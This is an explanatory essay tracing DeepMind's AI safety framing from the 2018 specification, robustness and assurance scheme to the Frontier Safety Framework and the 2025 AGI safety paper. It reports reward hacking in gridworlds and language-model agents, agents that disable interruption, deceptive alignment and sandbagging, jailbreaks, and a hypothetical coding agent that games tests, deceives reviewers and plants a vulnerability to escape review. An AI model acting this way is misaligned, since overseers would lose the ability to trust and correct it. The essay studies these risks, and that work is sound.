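# DeepMind's 2018 framing of AI safety (specification, robustness, assurance) and what took its place

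## The 2018 framing: three kinds of safety problem

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London that Google bought in 2014. On 27 September 2018 its safety team opened a research blog with "Building safe artificial intelligence: specification, robustness, and assurance", a post by Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues. The post sorts technical AI safety problems into the three kinds named in its title. Specification means making what a system pursues match what its designers want. Robustness means keeping the system within safe limits under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Assurance means being able to monitor, understand and restrain the system while it runs.

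The team offered this framework as provisional. Team member Victoria Krakovna announced the blog in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018), quoting the post's statement that later entries would "broadly fit within the framework outlined here", though the team's views would "inevitably evolve over time". DeepMind's two main safety documents are now organized differently. The Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 starts from dangerous capabilities, and a long paper of April 2025 starts from the ways harm can come about. The 2018 safety team worked mostly on one kind of machine, and the three categories are easiest to follow with that machine in mind.

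### Agents that learn from reward

The machine was a reinforcement learning agent, a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical score for its actions from a rule called the reward function. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible over time. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but most tasks that people care about have no score, so somebody has to invent one. Jan Leike, then on DeepMind's technical AI safety team, warned in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that if you give a very powerful system an objective that is easy to write down but isn't what you care about, "you get what you specified but not what you wanted".

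Leike's own research was on learning the reward function from people. With colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, he had taught a small simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person watched pairs of video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to imitate those judgements, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximised the predicted reward.

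This worked while the person kept giving feedback. When the feedback stopped, the agent kept learning and drifted into strange movements unlike any the person had rated, but the predictor still gave them high scores. The underlying problem is called distributional shift, a difference between the situations in which a system learned and those it meets in use. Leike told Wiblin that neural networks handle it especially badly because they estimate their own uncertainty poorly and keep giving confident answers.

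### A cleaning robot in three kinds of trouble

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the field a stock example, a robot that cleans an office. If its designers reward it for speed, it may knock over a vase because going around takes longer. If they reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera or cover the spill with something opaque. In both cases the robot does what it is rewarded for, and the fault lies in the reward function.

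These are specification problems. According to Richard Ngo's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, the 2018 post defined specification as agreement between an "ideal specification", meaning what the operator truly wants, and the system's actual behaviour. The post's examples of specification problems included side effects, such as the vase, and the creation of dangerous sub-agents, which are further AI systems that an agent sets up to help with its task. An office robot that could build helpers might use a few to do the floors, and nobody would have checked how they behave around vases.

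Even with the right reward function, the robot can do harm if its owner moves it from the office to a factory floor, where habits that were fine among desks are dangerous near machinery. It can also do harm while still learning, by trying a new way of mopping and pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket. Researchers call this problem safe exploration, since a system that learns by trial and error has to try some actions before it knows what they do. Somebody may also tamper with what the robot sees. Leike described images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a network's answer. The attacker does not need a copy of the network, because an attack developed on one network tends to work on others trained on the same data. According to Ngo, Ortega and Maini put distributional shift, safe exploration and adversarial inputs under robustness, which they took to include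 recovering from such failures as well as preventing them.

Assurance addresses the possibility that the designers handled specification or robustness badly, or can't tell how well they handled them. Somebody still has to notice that the robot is heading for the socket and stop it. Ngo's summary divides assurance into monitoring, such as interpretability (working out what goes on inside a trained network), and enforcement, such as interruptibility (the ability to halt or override a system). For the cleaning robot, this would mean a way to read off what it currently classifies as a mess, and a working stop button.

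### What assurance added to the 2017 division

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), published ten months before the blog opened, used only two categories and defined them mathematically. It presents a set of worlds, none larger than ten cells by ten, in which an agent moves one cell at a time. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which it does not. R\* measures how well the agent does what the designers actually want, including safety. A world poses a specification problem if R and R\* differ, and a robustness problem if they are identical but something else makes good performance hard.

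One specification world is a boat race. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, while R\* counts net progress round the track. Moving back and forth over one arrow earns as much as racing, and both of the learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tried ended up doing this. One robustness world has a lake of lava with a bridge across it. After a million training steps, the experimenters shifted the bridge by one cell and tested the agents on the new map. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points, less one point per step, but the two algorithms averaged −72.5 and −78.5, and some agents ran straight at the lava.

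Leike and colleagues used the definition to suggest that specification should come first in safety research. An agent that becomes more robust collects more reward, so it has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, but a faulty reward function gives it no incentive to correct the fault. This argument is good for an agent that is still learning, but weaker for the agents in the lava world, which had finished training when the bridge moved and could no longer learn from the change.

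The two-part scheme had no category for interpretability (looking inside an agent) or formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has some property), and assurance supplied one. Leike and colleagues had left both out because they found them hard to express as gridworlds. They also warned that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists, and that trust in a system would need those other techniques.

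The 2018 framing also moved at least one problem, interruptibility. In 2017 it came under specification, as a problem about incentives. The agent's route to the goal crosses a tile that halts it half the time, and a halted agent loses a point per step until the episode ends, so it scores higher under R by detouring to a button that disables the interruption. In Ngo's account of the 2018 post, interruptibility is instead a tool for the operator. Both descriptions are accurate, because the operator needs a way to interrupt the agent and the agent must have no reason to disable it.

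A much later experiment shows why scores alone were not enough. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote the gridworlds as text and ran four language models on them, still using the 2017 division. On the interruption world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41 on the hidden measure, R\*, which is about the maximum, so it appeared willing to let people switch it off. In fact, the model had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked straight into it. R\* could not distinguish a safe agent from a confused one, and the researchers discovered the mistake only by reading the model's recorded steps.

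The older categories held up reasonably well in the same study. The models handled most of the robustness worlds, but all four averaged below zero on the shifted lava map. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow tile, much as the 2017 agents had. Çağatan and Zhao had withheld the goal from the models, so some of this could be due to not knowing the goal. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22, still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored with no instructions.

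### First reactions

Ngo liked the 2018 scheme for separating the properties people want an AI to have from the mechanisms that limit the damage if it lacks them, and thought it improved on the gridworlds division. Ngo had two complaints. The first was that the scheme did not treat scaling as a central concern, unlike other research programmes such as iterated amplification, in which people use weaker AI systems to help train stronger ones. A method that works on a system at or below human level may fail on one far above it. The second concerned distributional shift. Ngo argued that whether a system keeps the same goals in new situations should count as specification, because smarter systems will take on tasks ever further from their training and because making a system bigger is itself a kind of shift.

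Rohin Shah, who ran the newsletter, replied in the same issue. Shah later joined DeepMind and led the 2025 paper; in an interview recorded in December 2025, Wiblin introduced Shah as the company's head of AGI Safety and Alignment (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches skilled people across most kinds of mental work). Shah answered that scaling is a requirement for solutions, whereas the post classified problems. That seems right, but a complete list of problems can still fail to show that today's solutions will stop working. Shah could see distributional shift as either a specification or a robustness problem, and admitted to wanting a more precise idea of the boundary between the two.

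The 2017 definition classes a problem as robustness if R equals R\*, but this does not settle every case, because R is a rule outside the agent. Training gives the agent whatever behaviour R happened to reinforce, and several different goals may fit the same training record. A cleaning robot might learn in an office where all the rubbish is on the floor. Moved to a workshop, it steers well but throws out every tool that somebody has set down. The reward function was right and the robot is competent, yet it is pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers later named this goal misgeneralisation. Leike's backflip agent is even harder to classify. Its reward predictor failed under distributional shift, which is a robustness failure, and so gave the agent a wrong reward, which is a specification failure.

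### The framing in use

Two months after the post, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, cited it for both specification and robustness problems and set out a research programme built on the backflip method. They hoped to solve all specification problems at once with a correct reward function, because side effects, sub-agents and resistance to the off switch are all cases of an agent with bad incentives. They gave a short proof that such a function exists. Let H be the set of all histories (sequences of actions and observations) in which the agent behaves as intended. If H is not empty, the function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. An agent that is optimal under this reward stays inside H with probability 1.

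The proof does not help find the function, as Leike and colleagues acknowledged. Their approach therefore depends on learning it from people. Leike and colleagues assumed that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. One of their illustrations shows how this can go wrong. When experimenters froze a learned reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it, the predicted score rose while the real score collapsed.

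The rest of the programme fits the three categories loosely. Robustness appears among the reasons why an agent with the right reward function might still misbehave. A section on establishing trust covers testing, interpretability and formal verification, which make up much of assurance, but off-switch problems return to specification, where the gridworlds paper had put them. Scalability comes first in the list of properties that a solution must have, which is where Shah had said it belonged. The programme proposed to achieve it recursively, by training one agent with human feedback, using that agent to help people evaluate a more capable one, and repeating the process. It was an open question whether errors would shrink or accumulate with each repetition.

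The vocabulary also reached policy research. In 2021, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened a series of briefs for policymakers by grouping AI safety problems into robustness, assurance and specification, with definitions close to DeepMind's. It then published a separate brief on each. The specification brief, *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, borrowed a comparison with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for.

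*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) then used a version of the scheme to map the research literature. A footnote credits the post by Ortega and Maini and a list of fellowship topics from the funder Open Philanthropy. The paper's three areas were robustness, interpretability and reward learning, which made its scheme slightly narrower than the original. Reward learning is one way of attacking specification problems, and interpretability is the monitoring half of assurance, so the new scheme left out ways of stopping a system.

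### Kohli's case from software engineering

Several teams at DeepMind worked on safety. Leike described this work as a portfolio in Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The technical AGI safety team had groups studying agents' incentives, how trained agents reach decisions, and reward modelling, while people elsewhere in the company worked on adversarial inputs and verification. Pushmeet Kohli led a sister team on the safety of present-day machine learning. He thought that the two teams' problems were basically the same and that engineers had faced them before.

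In *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable*, Kohli told Wiblin and Harris (2019) that programmers used to spell out how a program should do its work. In machine learning they say what they want, mostly through examples. The examples are only a partial specification, so the question is whether the trained system has captured the rest. Software engineers have long asked the same question about their products, and decades of work on testing and verification made operating system crashes far rarer than they were in the 1990s. When Wiblin remarked that nobody employs separate engineers to stop a bridge falling down, Kohli agreed that safety belongs in the design from the start.

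His team borrowed its methods from that history. One, adaptive testing, uses each answer from the system to choose the next question and so steer the tests toward failures. Another, abstract interpretation, checks a whole region of inputs at once. Just as six flat surfaces can enclose every point in a room, a handful of equations can enclose infinitely many slightly altered versions of a picture. The researchers follow that enclosed region through the network. If the label stays the same throughout, they have proved the result for every version in the region, whereas testing would have covered only a sample.

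Kohli himself acknowledged that "you can only verify what you can specify." A narrow language of requirements may be enough for a narrow system, but he did not know what the language would be for a system able to take on any task.

Discussing the interview in the newsletter, Shah liked the analogy with programming and had used it too, but doubted that it carries over to advanced AI. Mistakes with a traffic light can also be extremely costly, but engineers can probably specify its safety constraints formally. Mistakes with advanced AI may be as costly or worse, and nobody can formally specify what people want. Kohli had called learning the specification a key area for research, but Shah still thought the problem differed in kind from earlier engineering problems. He guessed that Kohli would disagree, but was not sure why.

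Judging by the interview, they were closer than that suggests, since Kohli also thought specification was harder than verification. The cleaning robot illustrates their remaining difference. Engineers could state, and perhaps prove, that the robot will not mistake a phone for a sweet wrapper when the light changes slightly, but nobody has a formula for leaving alone whatever people in the office would mind losing. Leike and colleagues had considered verifying a system against a specification that another model had learned from people, but conceded that such a proof is only as good as the learned specification.

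## The Frontier Safety Framework: from kinds of problem to dangerous capabilities

Kohli and Leike were both trying to get a system to do what people want. Language models open to the public added a problem, because a few users want to break into a hospital's computers or make a nerve agent. Developers need to know whether the model is able to help these users, since the problem can wait if it isn't. That question didn't arise for an agent in a ten-by-ten gridworld, and classing the problem as specification, on the grounds that the designers don't want the model to help, doesn't answer it.

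### Why attention moved to capabilities

In the December 2025 interview, which 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, Shah described a survey that DeepMind used to run among its researchers on existential risk and other kinds of safety. The researchers were asked what had changed their minds about safety over time. Shah said that, with "literally just one exception", they answered with some gain in capabilities. He gave the example of GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023.

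Shah was speaking from memory, for himself and not for Google, and did not say how many people had answered. The answers also explain why individual researchers came to care about safety, which is a slightly different question from why a company reorganised its documents. But they fit Shah's account of how DeepMind treated jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A year or two before the interview, outside researchers were presenting jailbreaks as evidence that companies were bad at aligning their models. Shah said DeepMind had not even tried to stop jailbreaks, because its models were not capable enough for any misuse scenario to worry it much. By late 2025 the models were becoming that capable, and DeepMind was trying to stop them from being jailbroken. The 2018 scheme would class a jailbreak as a robustness problem because it is an adversarial input,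 regardless of how much damage the model could do.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023 by Toby Shevlane and colleagues at DeepMind and other institutions, had proposed organising safety work around capabilities. Developers would run dangerous capability evaluations to find out whether a model could do extreme harm, for instance by carrying out cyberattacks, manipulating people or helping somebody acquire weapons. They would also run alignment evaluations to find out whether it was inclined to do such harm. They would then use the results to decide whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, how tightly to secure it and what to tell outsiders. Google turned the capability part of the proposal into company procedure within a year, but took much longer to do the same with the alignment part.

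### From threat to decision

Google published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), starts from a threat model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. Google's staff identify the main foreseeable paths to that harm and the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause it. They call this minimum a Critical Capability Level (CCL). A CCL describes what a model can do without safeguards, so a model can reach one and still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough.

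Three of the five CCLs concern misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threats, help with cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation of what people believe and do. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than before, and the "automation" level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google includes these two levels because very fast progress could leave society less able to manage every other risk from AI.

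The next step is early-warning evaluations, tests built around the threat model. Testers give the model tools and extra computing time because the people who later build on it will do the same. For each CCL, Google also sets an alert threshold a little below the level itself. This gap, called the safety buffer, should be wide enough that a model just under the alert threshold will not reach the CCL before Google's next full assessment.

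The buffer only works if capabilities grow fairly smoothly. Shah thinks they do, relative to the computing power and labour that go into them, and so sees little danger in relying on tests from a month ago or on the previous model. When tests hold up a launch, the testers come under pressure to rush because everyone wants the launch soon. Shah made an exception for a model's inclinations, which small changes late in training can alter a good deal. Google's written rule is stricter than this argument requires. It calls for a full assessment before the first outside release of each new frontier model, with an exception for small, low-risk releases. Later versions need another full assessment only if their capabilities have grown enough to undermine the original case for release.

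When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google's experts, sometimes with outside help, assess how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan. The plan usually includes security measures and deployment measures. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, from theft. Deployment measures, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and monitoring how people use it, make it harder to abuse. If the experts judge that the model is still far from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

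The last step is to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model below every threshold passes. If a model has reached a CCL, "the appropriate governance function" inside Google has to accept a safety case before the model is released. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

The Framework is therefore a different kind of document from the 2018 post. Ortega and Maini sorted research problems so that researchers could see how their work fitted together, and they set no standard for a model to pass or fail. The Framework sets rules for deciding what to test, when to test it, and what has to be true before Google releases a model. Both documents remain useful, since a researcher can study jailbreaks as a robustness problem and a colleague can use the results in a safety case.

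### The cyberattack threshold in full

A model reaches "cyber uplift level 1" if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a model can reach the level even if it is no better than its competitors. Google compares the model with competitors only when deciding about release.

Gemini 3 Pro's results show how much interpretation the tests need. Shah discussed them in reply to criticisms of Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The model had scored 11 out of 12 on a set of hacking challenges, partly by finding an easier route than the testers intended. Experts who reviewed the attempt thought the model could probably have managed the harder route too, so Google counted the attempt as a success. Google still concluded that the model was below the CCL, relying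 heavily on a second test. It published no scores for that test, which Shah said was still being developed but was robust enough for the decision.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then crossed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' policies. Google designed the buffer for this situation, in which it has to plan for a model that will reach the dangerous level.

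For a model that does reach the level, Google recommends Security Level 2+. This adds protection against insiders and well-funded non-state groups to the second level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research organisation. The additions may include background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team. Google accepts that states might want to steal such a model. It argues that the harm to innovation would probably outweigh the benefits of stronger security, because defenders can automate too and society can adapt. That may be right, but it depends on defenders keeping up with attackers, and the Framework gives no figures to support the argument.

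Google then builds safeguards against misuse through its own services, such as jailbreak detection, user verification and rewards for people who report flaws, and has testers try to break them. To assess the remaining risk, it considers how well the safeguards held, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar ones. It can also consider other companies' models, and may count its own release as adding little risk if a rival's public model is equally capable and less well guarded. This is reasonable for any single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest.

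If the governance function accepts the safety case, Google releases the model, and it may revise the case in light of later incidents. These deployment rules apply only to releases outside the company. Google considers its ordinary background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address misuse by its own staff.

### Four versions in two years

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* had CCLs in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 2.0, in February 2025, added a recommended security level for each CCL (Google DeepMind, 2025). It also set CCLs for deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its own aims from the people overseeing it. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI governance documents, lists detection and monitoring among the responses to deceptive alignment.

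Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added harmful manipulation, gave AI research a section separate from misuse, and described the risk assessment more fully. Google DeepMind (2025) also said it had sharpened the definitions of the CCLs to identify the most critical threats. But the misalignment CCLs in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) were "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and had no acceptance criteria, so a model could have reached one without triggering any rule about its release.

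Version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, supplied such a rule through a new, lower kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL), which marks a risk of harm that is significant but not severe. One TCL covers CBRN threats. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get round basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it runs in. A model reaches this second TCL if Google cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. Google may then accept the risk if the safeguards are good enough, or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. The second ground brings in the other half of Shevlane and colleagues' proposal, almost three years after they made it. TCLs do not require a safety case.

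Google also merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, so the two research CCLs now mark the point where harm from misalignment could become severe. Smaller changes in wording matter too. In version 3.0, the deployment rules for AI research covered "large scale" use inside Google. In 3.1, they cover "high-risk" use, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research. Even a small project that lets a model work on Google's training systems could now fall under the rules. Version 3.1 also removes "for example" from the phrase "if, for example", which introduced the conditions for accepting a risk in 3.0.

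*Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) drew new attention to the Framework that September, but the article is about the April text. Rijo noted that version 3.1 was still the newest on DeepMind's list.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, on 30 September 2026 but at first withheld it from the public, according to the AFP story in Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A select group of cyber defenders got it first, through the Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that they could use it without the usual guardrails. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Thirteen days after the first announcement, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced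 access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The ability to find a vulnerability in hospital software is equally useful for repairing the software and for attacking it. Capability thresholds don't distinguish between these uses, so Google has to do so when it decides how to release a model. Its rules allow for this by treating a small, private release as less risky than a public one. For the release to defenders, Google gave up the model's refusals as a safeguard and relied on knowing who the users were. That would not work for the general public, so the wider release depended much more on the safeguards around the model.

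Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) follows the order of the Framework. It has CCL assessments for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, each with independent outside testing. It also has assessments for loss of control, its heading for AI research and misalignment. For CBRN, Google also considered whether the model had detected that it was being tested or was underperforming on purpose, either of which could make a dangerous model look safe. Google separately tested the safeguards for CBRN and cyberattacks, including their resistance to jailbreaks.

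Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, though some parts were becoming automated with people still involved. The Framework lets Google judge the two research CCLs using both tests and its own experience of how much AI is speeding up its work. Google reasons that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. But people outside the company can't easily check evidence drawn from Google's own experience.

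### Who checks Google's judgement

The same difficulty affects the rest of the procedure. Google writes the threat models, sets the alert thresholds and decides what risk is acceptable, and it acknowledges in the Framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". It involves outsiders where it thinks this is appropriate, and aims to inform governments if it judges that a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Shah's team cannot veto a launch. If Shah thought a launch unsafe, the concern would go to Shah's manager, Anca Dragan, who could recommend against it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule that recommendation.

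Outsiders therefore depend on what Google publishes, and in spring 2025 it published late. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. The article quoted Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who said that nobody would bring a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. According to a later Fortune story, Google called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate". Google then published a six-page model card, which Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, found "meager" on safety testing.

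The Gemini 3 Pro report drew similar complaints. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, objected on his blog that Google had not named its outside testers. Wiblin asked Shah about another of Mowshowitz's worries, that the standard for what counts as dangerous seems to rise as models approach a threshold. Shah answered that each generation makes it clearer what to test for, and that Google had made its CBRN threat models and tests more rigorous between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3. But he granted that from outside this is hard to distinguish from moving the goalposts. His concession matters because the Framework allows Google to move an alert threshold after a model has crossed it.

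Shah replied more broadly that firm rules would not fix this. A rule written before the evidence is in is either weak enough for clever people to get around or strict enough to impose huge burdens. It may also turn out to be wrong. Two or three years earlier, many safety researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so the models could help with alignment research. Now the prevailing view is that companies should filter such writing out, partly because a misaligned model could learn from it how to evade safeguards. A company that had committed itself to including more of it would now be doing harm.

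Shah also thinks such promises do not hold. The AI company Anthropic used the word "commit" freely in the first version of its equivalent document, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and later softened much of the language. People criticised Google's first Framework as weak because it avoided the word, but Shah thought it was a more accurate guide to what Google would do.

Shah would rather have expert third-party auditors get good access to the company, look at individual test questions and how Google graded them, and publish a report, probably with parts removed. When Wiblin compared this to how central banks supervise commercial banks, Shah called it "almost exactly the kind of model" to aim for. Shah was less sure it was politically feasible, and warned that some CBRN results are too dangerous to share with organisations whose information security is weaker than Google's.

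The case against fixed technical promises is strong, and the reversal over training data is a good example. The case is weaker against a promise to let auditors in, which doesn't depend on predicting the research. Shah had more sympathy for such promises but still thought they could backfire and companies could drop them. The Framework leaves outside scrutiny to Google's discretion, so it does not yet require the remedy Shah prefers. Auditors would also need a standard to audit against, and the obvious candidate is a set of thresholds that Google wrote down in advance, provided that it records when and why it changes them.

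## The 2025 paper: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks

Google's Framework deals with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, one threshold at a time. In April 2025, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a broader account of how advanced AI could do great harm and what a developer can do about it. The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and is mostly about the first two. Its strategy for misuse is the Framework.

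### Severe harm only

The paper covers only severe harm, meaning incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues set no exact threshold. A self-driving car crash does not count, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly, while the permanent destruction of humanity clearly does. They leave the cases in between for society to judge.

They drew this limit because severe harm calls for a different method. For most risks, they think developers should release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them, since precautions taken too early can do more harm than good. But severe harms have to be prevented before they happen. For example, the physicists of the Manhattan Project had to use calculations to rule out the possibility that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

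Early precautions rest on thin evidence, so some will turn out to be useless or harmful. Shah and colleagues compromise by working now on risks from capabilities they can foresee and deferring the rest. They consider systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They defer new risks from systems far beyond that level and the possibility that a system's goals will drift as it learns during use.

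### What the plan assumes

DeepMind's forecasts depend on five assumptions. One is that companies will go on building AI roughly as they do now, by training on more data with more computing power and better algorithms. If progress along these lines stalls, most of the danger will stop growing too. If a different method takes over, Shah and colleagues accept that they will have to rethink the plan. Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote the paper, discussed this assumption for about fifteen minutes on the podcast AXRP (2025).

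They also assume that AI will keep improving past human level. In chess, for example, the best program had a rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest that any person has reached is 2882. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but stress that forecasts vary widely. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey, that date was 2047.

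The fourth assumption is that progress may accelerate once AI systems do AI research. Shah and colleagues support it with a simple growth model. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the effort that goes into research. Then

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

where θ is a constant, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers c, the effort is I = cA, and the equation becomes

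dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ − β + 1)

The model produces runaway growth if the exponent on A is greater than 1, which happens when λ/β is greater than 1. Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates the paper uses, put this ratio at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In four other fields with poorer data, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model ignores the computing power that experiments need, which leads it to overestimate growth, and holds the number of computers fixed, which leads it to underestimate growth. It shows that runaway growth is possible, not that it is likely, and Shah and colleagues claim no more than that.

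The last assumption is continuity, meaning that capabilities grow smoothly with computing power and research effort. The Framework's safety buffer also relies on this. Sudden improvements are tolerable if they are rare, moderate and confined to a few skills. Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in the research literature where performance on a task jumped from chance to above 90% from one model to the next. In both cases they describe, the newer model used roughly ten times as much training computation as the previous one, or more.

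Short timelines, acceleration and continuity explain why Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that fit today's training methods. If AGI could arrive by 2030, a company needs measures it can quickly add to its existing process, and a theory that takes fifteen years may come too late. If progress speeds up, there will be even less time to switch to something new. And if capabilities grow smoothly, researchers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and fix them before the next, so the safeguards need not work on arbitrarily powerful systems from the start. Shah and colleagues still think slower research is worth funding, including the formal methods that Kohli's team worked on.

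There is some tension between acceleration and continuity. If AI systems do the research, capabilities that grow smoothly with research effort can still advance a long way in the few weeks people need to notice and fix a problem. Shah and colleagues propose using AI to speed up safety research as well, but they admit that it is hard to predict whether safety or capabilities research would gain more.

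### Four areas, sorted by intent

Misuse happens when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, for example by having it help attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment happens when the system itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving its overseers a convincing answer that it knows is wrong. A mistake happens when a short series of the system's outputs causes harm that the system did not know would result. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

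Shah and colleagues sorted the risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because this largely determines which safeguards work. Verifying users' identities can keep a terrorist away from a model, but does nothing about a model working against its developer. Unlike the Framework, the paper therefore does not sort risks by subject, such as cyberattacks or weapons.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that several governments support, treats loss of human control over AI as one risk, while Shah and colleagues split it into three. They count it as misuse if somebody sets an AI loose on purpose, because the defences resemble those against terrorists. They count it as misalignment if the AI escapes control against everyone's wishes, and as a structural risk if people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they no longer govern themselves.

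"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" states that its scheme "is not a categorization", since the areas overlap and do not cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse and would need safeguards from both areas. A less obvious gap is the developer who wants to cause harm. The definitions of misuse and misalignment both require harm against the developer's intent, so a company or government that builds an AI system to seize power fits neither. Such a case is not a mistake either, and it isn't structural, because changing one person's behaviour might well prevent it.

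*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), DeepMind's announcement of the paper, uses "accidents" where the paper has "mistakes". It describes misalignment as an AI pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions, and gives the example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that other people already have. The example also fits the paper's description of misalignment, which is broader and includes systems that do not pursue a goal in any ordinary sense.

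### What it means for an AI to know

The difference between misalignment and mistakes depends on what the system knew, so Shah and colleagues needed a definition of knowledge that works for a neural network. They look at why the system produced the harmful output. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, which means it must be present in the system or its training. A reason is extrinsic if it lies in the surroundings. Misalignment is harm that the system causes for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse.

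An AI agent running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. A chatbot also makes a mistake if it tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but has no way to detect that the user is at a funeral.

A system that rejects loan applications from minority groups too often is misaligned, because some part of the network changes its assessment according to the applicant's protected status. The system doesn't have to be able to report this, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the network's internal activity, to detect it.

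The paper's most serious case is an agent that writes software. Its developers reward it for the number of its proposed code changes they deploy, and it learns the goal of getting changes deployed rather than writing good code. At first it writes efficient code with tests that are too easy, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. As the developers come to trust it, they give it more permissions and check it less. It then inserts a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. This is misalignment because both the reward and the learned goal are intrinsic reasons for the agent's behavior. Because the agent also deceives its developers, it is the kind of misalignment that worries Shah and colleagues most.

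They are unsure how likely such a case is. They expect models to become able to plan and training to reward some unwanted goals, but they had not yet seen training produce an unwanted long-term goal. Shah later explained part of this doubt to Wiblin. He said companies will probably train AI on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so the natural prediction is a system that cheats to get a high score within that time. A system would need a much longer-term goal to have a reason to take over the world.

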